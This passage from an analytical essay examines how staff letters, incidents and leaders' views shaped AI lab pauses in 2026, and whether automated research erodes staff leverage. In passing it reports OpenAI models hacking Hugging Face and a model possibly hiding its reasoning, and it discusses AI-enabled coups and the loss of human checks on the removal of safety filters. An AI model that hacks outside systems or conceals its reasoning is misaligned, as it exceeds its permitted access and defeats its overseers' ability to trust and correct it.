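| Altman and Amodei called for slower development by 12 September | Coxon had resigned, and staff were urging executives to pause | Anthropic had called for a pause mechanism in June, and Pachocki had backed voluntary slowdowns on 6 September |
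| Anthropic disclosed the pretraining delay on 26 October | Staff had lobbied for months, but Axios had not yet published its report | The company was preparing to list its shares |

The incidents best explain OpenAI's first pause. The two employees' earlier warning about monitoring had not changed the testing schedule, but the company stopped some training after the hack. The warning may still have helped managers see what had gone wrong. By 29 July, Altman had named the hack as the reason for the pause, so a letter published on 28 July had almost no time to have any effect.

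Incidents explain Anthropic's pretraining delay less well. Amodei wrote that it was "not due to any safety or security incidents", in a passage reproduced in the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). What happened at OpenAI could still have influenced him, even if Anthropic had no accident of its own.

The leaders' existing views explain much of what they said in September. On 4 June, before the hack, the letter and Coxon's resignation, Anthropic had publicly called for a coordinated way to pause AI development. Amodei argued that month in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions moved far too slowly for a technology advancing this quickly. Pachocki published his support for voluntary slowdowns a day or two before Coxon resigned. But these views don't explain why the companies acted between July and November rather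 than earlier.

The best evidence for staff influence is the statement Anthropic published when it announced its temporary slowdown. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic mentioned in it that many employees had signed the letter, and promised to "say more in the coming weeks" about helping to coordinate the pace of development. Amodei's essay followed about ten days later. The letter therefore probably influenced the essay, or at least gave Amodei a reason to write it. Coxon did not prompt the promise, because Anthropic made it before he resigned, but he may have made Amodei publish sooner or write more bluntly.

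Staff pressure may also explain why Altman spoke to employees when he did. His remark committed him to little, because he offered to slow down only if rivals did too. A chief executive with worried researchers and an upcoming stock market listing has good reason to reassure staff in this way.

The Axios report cannot have caused Anthropic's delay, although Anthropic announced the delay less than a week later. The company had already disclosed it to investors on 26 October, as NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported. In the filing, Anthropic gave protection against theft as the reason. Preventing theft is in Anthropic's commercial interest as well as the public's, so the company might have made the same decision even if its staff had no worries about AI.

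The incidents probably caused most of the early pauses, and leaders who already favoured slowing down probably decided what form the later measures took. Staff most likely affected how soon and how publicly those leaders committed themselves. Staff may have had more influence than this suggests, because executives learn much of what they believe about AI risk from their own researchers. If Marks is right that senior people are more worried, it is also hard to separate staff pressure from leaders' views. For example, Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan signed the letter as employees but help to run their companies.

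#### Evidence that would settle it

Dated records of who first proposed each pause, and why, would be the most useful evidence of whether staff influenced it. Suppose Anthropic's security team recommended a pretraining delay in June and executives approved it in October. Incidents or staff pressure in between might have persuaded the executives, but neither would have been the source of the idea. If the first proposal appears in notes from a meeting with worried researchers, the case for staff influence is much stronger.

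Drafts of Amodei's essay would show whether he changed it after Coxon resigned. Records of staff departures and rejected job offers would also be useful, particularly if executives discussed them before agreeing to slow down. Those records would show what the executives believed about p, the chance that staff would leave, in the condition for a successful threat, p × L > C.

Anthropic's schedule for its computers would show whether the company gave up anything by delaying. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would use its computers for later stages of training anyway. If the computers were not free until January, the company lost almost nothing by waiting, and almost any reason would be enough to explain the delay. If they were free in November, executives gave up something valuable, and the reason they gave one another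 at the time would matter a great deal.

### How the response compares with the requests

Staff asked for several different things, and the companies went furthest towards the mildest requests.

| What staff wanted | What had happened by early December |
|---|---|
| US support for international tools to pace AI development | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request, which only governments can grant |
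| A pause until proper safeguards exist | Both companies paused some work for weeks, and OpenAI then resumed |
| No release of models that staff consider unsafe | OpenAI adopted requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back "even when it costs us" |
| An end to training new models | Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" |

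Anthropic's six-week delay will also postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks, according to the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Its model predicts a median postponement of 2 to 3 days, about 6 percent of the delay. Lifland (2026), who reported the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

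Delaying one task postpones the final result only if other work has to wait for it. Suppose a company needs ten months of research and a three-month training run to build a dangerous model, and can do both at once. Starting the training run six weeks late doesn't change the finishing date, because the research still takes longer. Anthropic's researchers likewise continue their other work while pretraining is delayed.

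Amodei also announced a measure that may matter more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable. The wait is shorter than six weeks, but it would apply to one model after another. If Anthropic kept this rule throughout the coming acceleration in AI progress, Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which under the same forecasting model would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

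These estimates are uncertain, and time is only one measure of a delay's value. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to stop a foreign government from stealing its next model, the delay could be worthwhile even if it postponed nothing. But a researcher who asked for years to solve alignment has received very little of that time.

### Objections to slowing down

#### Competition and antitrust law

No company wants to slow down while its rivals continue. Suppose two companies each get a payoff of 8 if both slow down and 5 if both race. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 5.

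A penalty of 4 for racing would make slowing down the better choice whatever the rival does, because racing would then be worth 6 against a rival that slows down and 1 against a rival that races. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to be 8. This is why the letter's signers wanted governments to develop reliable ways of checking what companies do.

Staff could impose part of the penalty themselves if researchers at both companies were prepared to leave whichever one raced. A protest at a single company cannot do this and might help its rival. An organisation that covers several companies, as the Coalition hopes to, therefore has an advantage over a union or petition at one of them.

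Competition is a weaker argument against small delays. Anthropic postponed pretraining without waiting for an agreement, although it told investors that pauses could cost it revenue and leave it behind competitors. But competition visibly affects other decisions. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) notes that OpenAI's safety framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar safeguards. It also reports that OpenAI released Astra even though testers had told the company they could not determine whether it was safe.

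Staff who want their employers to promise one another a pause may be asking for something illegal, because competitors who jointly decide to produce less can break antitrust law. Two people told The New York Times that the companies feared this. Each company may still slow down on its own, and American law generally lets competitors lobby the government together. The signers of the July letter avoided much of the problem by asking for government action instead of a private deal.

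#### China

Executives also worry that Chinese developers would overtake American ones if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. A slowdown would leave them with less to copy. The article concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would reduce the American lead but probably not end it. Longer testing before release might not reduce the lead at all, because Chinese companies would also have to wait longer to learn from new models.

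This makes China a poor reason to reject a six-week delay, particularly one that makes theft harder, but a better reason to reject a long pause by American companies alone. Lifland thinks that AI development needs to be slower for many years, and that the United States therefore probably needs an agreement with China.

#### Self-interest

Critics suspect that the calls for caution are marketing. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm when the company had planned to start pretraining or when it will. Anthropic had described the delay to investors as a risk in October, and presented it as safety leadership only after its shares were trading. It also released new models on 9 November, ten days before the listing. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of Amodei's announcement, although index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons.

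Anthropic could face legal action for a false statement in its filing, so it probably did postpone something. Whether the delay was a sacrifice is less clear. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that most of the slowdown would have to apply to the whole industry, and that Anthropic's business depends on automating its own research. If so, Anthropic has a reason to support rules that also bind its rivals, even if its leaders sincerely fear the technology.

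The charge applies less to the staff than to their employers. Most people gave up nothing by signing the July letter, and some may have hoped it would make their company look responsible. But the employees who wanted training to stop were arguing for something that would lower the value of their own shares, and anyone who resigns gives up unvested stock. Outside evaluators could test the charge against Anthropic by comparing its original training schedule with what it did in January. They could also check whether it followed its 14-day rule, which exempts safety research and lets the company decide what counts as safety research.

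## Whether automated research weakens the position of staff

The people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" warned that AI might soon automate AI research. If it does, their employers may need fewer researchers, and a threat to leave will be less effective. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, the journalist Garrison Lovely calls researchers at the leading companies irreplaceable for now, but thinks they are working to make themselves obsolete and will lose their leverage before other workers do.

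### The argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Staff have leverage because companies find them hard to replace.
2. AI does a growing share of their work.
3. A strike or mass resignation will therefore cost a developer less each year.

Automated research would lower L in the condition for a successful threat, p × L > C. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Project Maven, similarly said that companies hoped AI might replace some engineers. Supporters of the DeepMind union want assurances about redundancies caused by automation, so at least some of them expect it to threaten their jobs.

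Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made a related argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Leaders have always needed people such as soldiers and officials to carry out their plans, and this has limited what leaders can do because those people sometimes refuse. AI systems that did the same work could remove that limit. The paper is about small groups seizing control of a country, which is far more serious than a dispute over a product launch. But executives who need fewer people to carry out a decision also face fewer possible refusals.

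The conclusion about strikes doesn't follow from the premises alone. If AI does 90 percent of a job but nobody can finish it without the other 10 percent, the people who do that part can still stop the work by striking.

### How much agents can do alone

OpenAI published the most detailed figures in *Research acceleration* (November 2026). In October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Part of the increase may have come from researchers delegating different tasks. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of assignments to monitor training runs, but at 35 percent of those to launch them and 25 percent of those to write code for the systems that serve models to users.

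During a strike, nobody would be there to fix the agents' failures. If an experiment needs five tasks in a row, and an agent gets one attempt at each with independent failures, a 23 percent success rate per task gives it a 0.23⁵, or less than 0.1 percent, chance of completing the experiment. That chance rises to only 2 percent at a 46 percent success rate, but to 59 percent at a 90 percent success rate. Staff might therefore keep most of their leverage through years of improvement and then lose it quickly. Agents can retry, so they would do better than this in practice, but only if they noticed their mistakes. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain serious errors.

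In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calculates that agents at Google reach 80 percent reliability only on tasks that take a person about nine minutes, and agents at OpenAI only on tasks that take 16 minutes. Forecasts based on standard tests had implied tasks of several hours.

Google DeepMind's figures also show that people do much of the work. AI wrote more than 75 percent of its production code, but about 88 percent of changes still needed a human contribution in September, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). Agents handled the other 11.9 percent from start to finish, up from 7.5 percent in April. The agents' share will pass half in about 16 months if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate, or in more than three and a half years if it gains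 the same number of percentage points every month. Two data points are too few to tell which is more likely.

The 88 percent figure is also only indirect evidence that staff have leverage. Google needs somebody to correct the agents' code, but many engineers could probably do it, including new hires.

Some evidence points to faster change. DeepMind's October report found no significant speed-up in research overall, but Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the company, said in November that AI's help in building its successors was driving recent gains (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Naam notes METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal measure of capability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, probably mostly because of AI's help. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

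#### What researchers would trade for their agents

OpenAI also asked research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. This may mean that a walkout by 40 percent of the team would do a lot of harm, though an executive might conclude that it would do little.

If the researchers are right, 60 people with agents produce about as much as 100 without them. Call that output 100 units. If output rises in proportion to headcount, 100 people with agents produce

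100 / 0.6 ≈ 167 units

A walkout by 40 of them would then lose the company 67 units, up from 40 before the agents arrived. Agents increase the loss from a strike as long as each agent needs a person to direct it. If the 60 who stayed could also direct their absent colleagues' agents, the loss would be much smaller. That may already be partly possible, since two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once at peak times, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

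### Why a few people may matter more

As agents take over the tasks that are easier to automate, the harder ones take up more of researchers' time and could hold back progress, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, likewise argue that speeding up some tasks in science in general may achieve little if other essential tasks stay slow.

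For example, a researcher might spend one day deciding what to try and nine days writing code and running the experiment. If agents reduce the nine days to one, the researcher can complete five projects in the ten days that one used to take. If the researcher is then away for ten days, the company loses five projects instead of one.

The work that remains for staff is mostly choosing directions, designing experiments and finding out why training has gone wrong. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, the pretraining researchers developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Another researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

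#### An example with 1,000 researchers

Average leverage can fall even as a few people gain more. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, ten of whom make the decisions that everyone else's work depends on. Staff want a concession that would cost $300 million, the executives are certain that staff will carry out their threat to leave, and the total loss is the sum of the losses from each departure.

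| Loss to the company | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 990 leaves | $1 million | $0.3 million |
| One of the ten leaves | $20 million | $50 million |
| Average per researcher | $1.19 million | $0.8 million |
| 400 of the 990 leave | $400 million | $120 million |
| Seven of the ten leave | $140 million | $350 million |

Before automation, 400 ordinary researchers can force the concession by leaving, but the ten leading researchers cannot. After automation, seven of the ten can force it, while all 990 ordinary researchers together fall just short, at $297 million.

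Seven people can agree over dinner, without the petitions and early signers that a large protest needs. But the company can break up a small group cheaply. If it persuades two of the seven to stay, the threatened loss falls to $250 million and it can refuse. Paying those two $50 million each would cost a third as much as conceding. Alex Turner feared this when he tried to get Jeff Dean to oppose Google's Pentagon contract alone.

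What most staff want may also matter less. In 2018 thousands of Google employees could pressure the company themselves, but the 250 who petitioned Dean in 2026 were asking him to use his leverage on their behalf. Leverage concentrated in a few people doesn't help other staff if those few are content or are executives themselves.

#### Pay and hiring

Recent pay and hiring fit this division fairly well. Lovely writes that leading researchers can command "billion-dollar compensation packages". Employment among younger software developers, by contrast, has fallen 20 percent since its peak in late 2022, according to a Stanford analysis cited in Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Snap, which owns Snapchat, cut its planned headcount once AI was writing 65 percent of its new code.

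High pay is good evidence that companies find these researchers hard to replace now, but weak evidence that they will still be hard to replace in 2028. A company that expected to automate research soon might pay even more for the people who could help it do so before its competitors. The fall in junior employment may also have other causes, such as technology companies' heavy hiring during the pandemic.

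### Layoffs and Meta's tracking programme

Layoffs also weaken staff by reducing their chance of finding another job. In *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*, Bansal (2026) reported in June that technology companies had laid off close to 400,000 people since 2025. Dan Freedman, a Google engineer and union member, said that engineers used to have several alternatives and no longer do. In the game-theoretic version of Hirschman's argument, people without a good alternative cannot credibly threaten to leave.

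But insecurity also gives people a reason to organise. Freedman said that conversations about organising had doubled in a year. A Meta employee in London said colleagues had considered high pay a fair exchange for some risk of dismissal until the company also began monitoring their computers.

In April 2026 Meta told its American staff that a programme called the Model Capability Initiative would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and take occasional screenshots, to train AI agents. Employees could help "simply by doing their daily work", according to a memo quoted in Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026).

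Programmes like this could undermine the power that, according to Mechanic, an employee gets from being the only person who knows how to do a task. If software records each step, the company may be able to teach the task to an agent, and the employee would then lose that power just by doing the job. A single employee's refusal to be recorded would not help, because the company could learn almost as much from everyone else's recordings.

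Staff responded with the *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative*, demanding that Meta not collect the data for training AI. They complained that when employees asked about privacy reviews, nobody provided a completed one. According to TNW (2026), on 12 May they put up flyers in several offices that called the tracking software an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and cited the National Labor Relations Act. That month Meta also laid off 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce.

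In early June, after more than 1,500 people had signed, Meta offered exemptions and let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time (Entrepreneur, *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*). On 22 June it paused the whole programme because an internal security failure had exposed the collected data to other staff (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*). Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data. The programme was still suspended in mid-September, and Meta planned to make it optional if it returned, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

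The petition probably led to the June concessions, which followed weeks of protest and in which Meta gave up little. The security failure explains the suspension better than the petition does. By September more than 1,800 people had signed, about 2.5 percent of the roughly 72,000 employees left after the layoffs. The signatories did not stop the programme by themselves, but they had warned about privacy before the failure, which would make it awkward for Meta to make recording compulsory again.

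There is no public evidence that Meta used the recordings to identify organisers, but employees who discussed the petition in a monitored application had reason to wonder who might read what they wrote.

### What staff know about the models

A strike deprives the company of labour, so it becomes weaker when the company can get the same labour elsewhere. But the importance of a warning depends on the information in it. If a tester has seen a model attack hospital computers, that information is no less important if the company could replace the tester the next day.

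Companies may need more of this knowledge as they automate. OpenAI recorded 77 percent more working time on safety and alignment in September than in January, partly because of new hires, and the growth sped up after its models hacked Hugging Face. A company that suspects a model is hiding its reasoning has good reason not to rely on what the model reports about itself.

Automation could still leave staff knowing less and make executives less dependent on their knowledge. TechRadar reports that agents had success rates of 69 percent on communication tasks and 58 percent on analysis, compared with 43 percent on building research infrastructure. Agents are therefore relatively good at the work through which testers influence decisions. If an agent chooses the tests and drafts the summary, the tester no longer decides what to measure or how to describe a borderline result.

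Staff may also talk to one another less. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that traffic fell on an internal channel where researchers used to ask colleagues for help, and that one team closed its support sessions. This saves time, but it also means fewer conversations about broken experiments, in which staff sometimes learn that colleagues share their worries about a model.

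Fewer people may see a problem at all. Suppose an executive wants to remove a safety filter quietly, and each engineer involved has a 10 percent chance of refusing or reporting it. With 12 engineers, the chance that at least one objects is

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72 percent

If agents reduce the number of engineers to two, it falls to 19 percent. Davidson and his co-authors worried about this loss of human cooperation, which could happen long before agents can do all of the research.

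Executives' use of AI could weaken or strengthen the influence of staff. Sundar Pichai uses AI to follow Google's model development and internal discussions, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. A chief executive who does this depends less on what subordinates choose to report. But he might also see a tester's warning that managers would have softened or left out, if testers still write frankly in discussions they know he can search.
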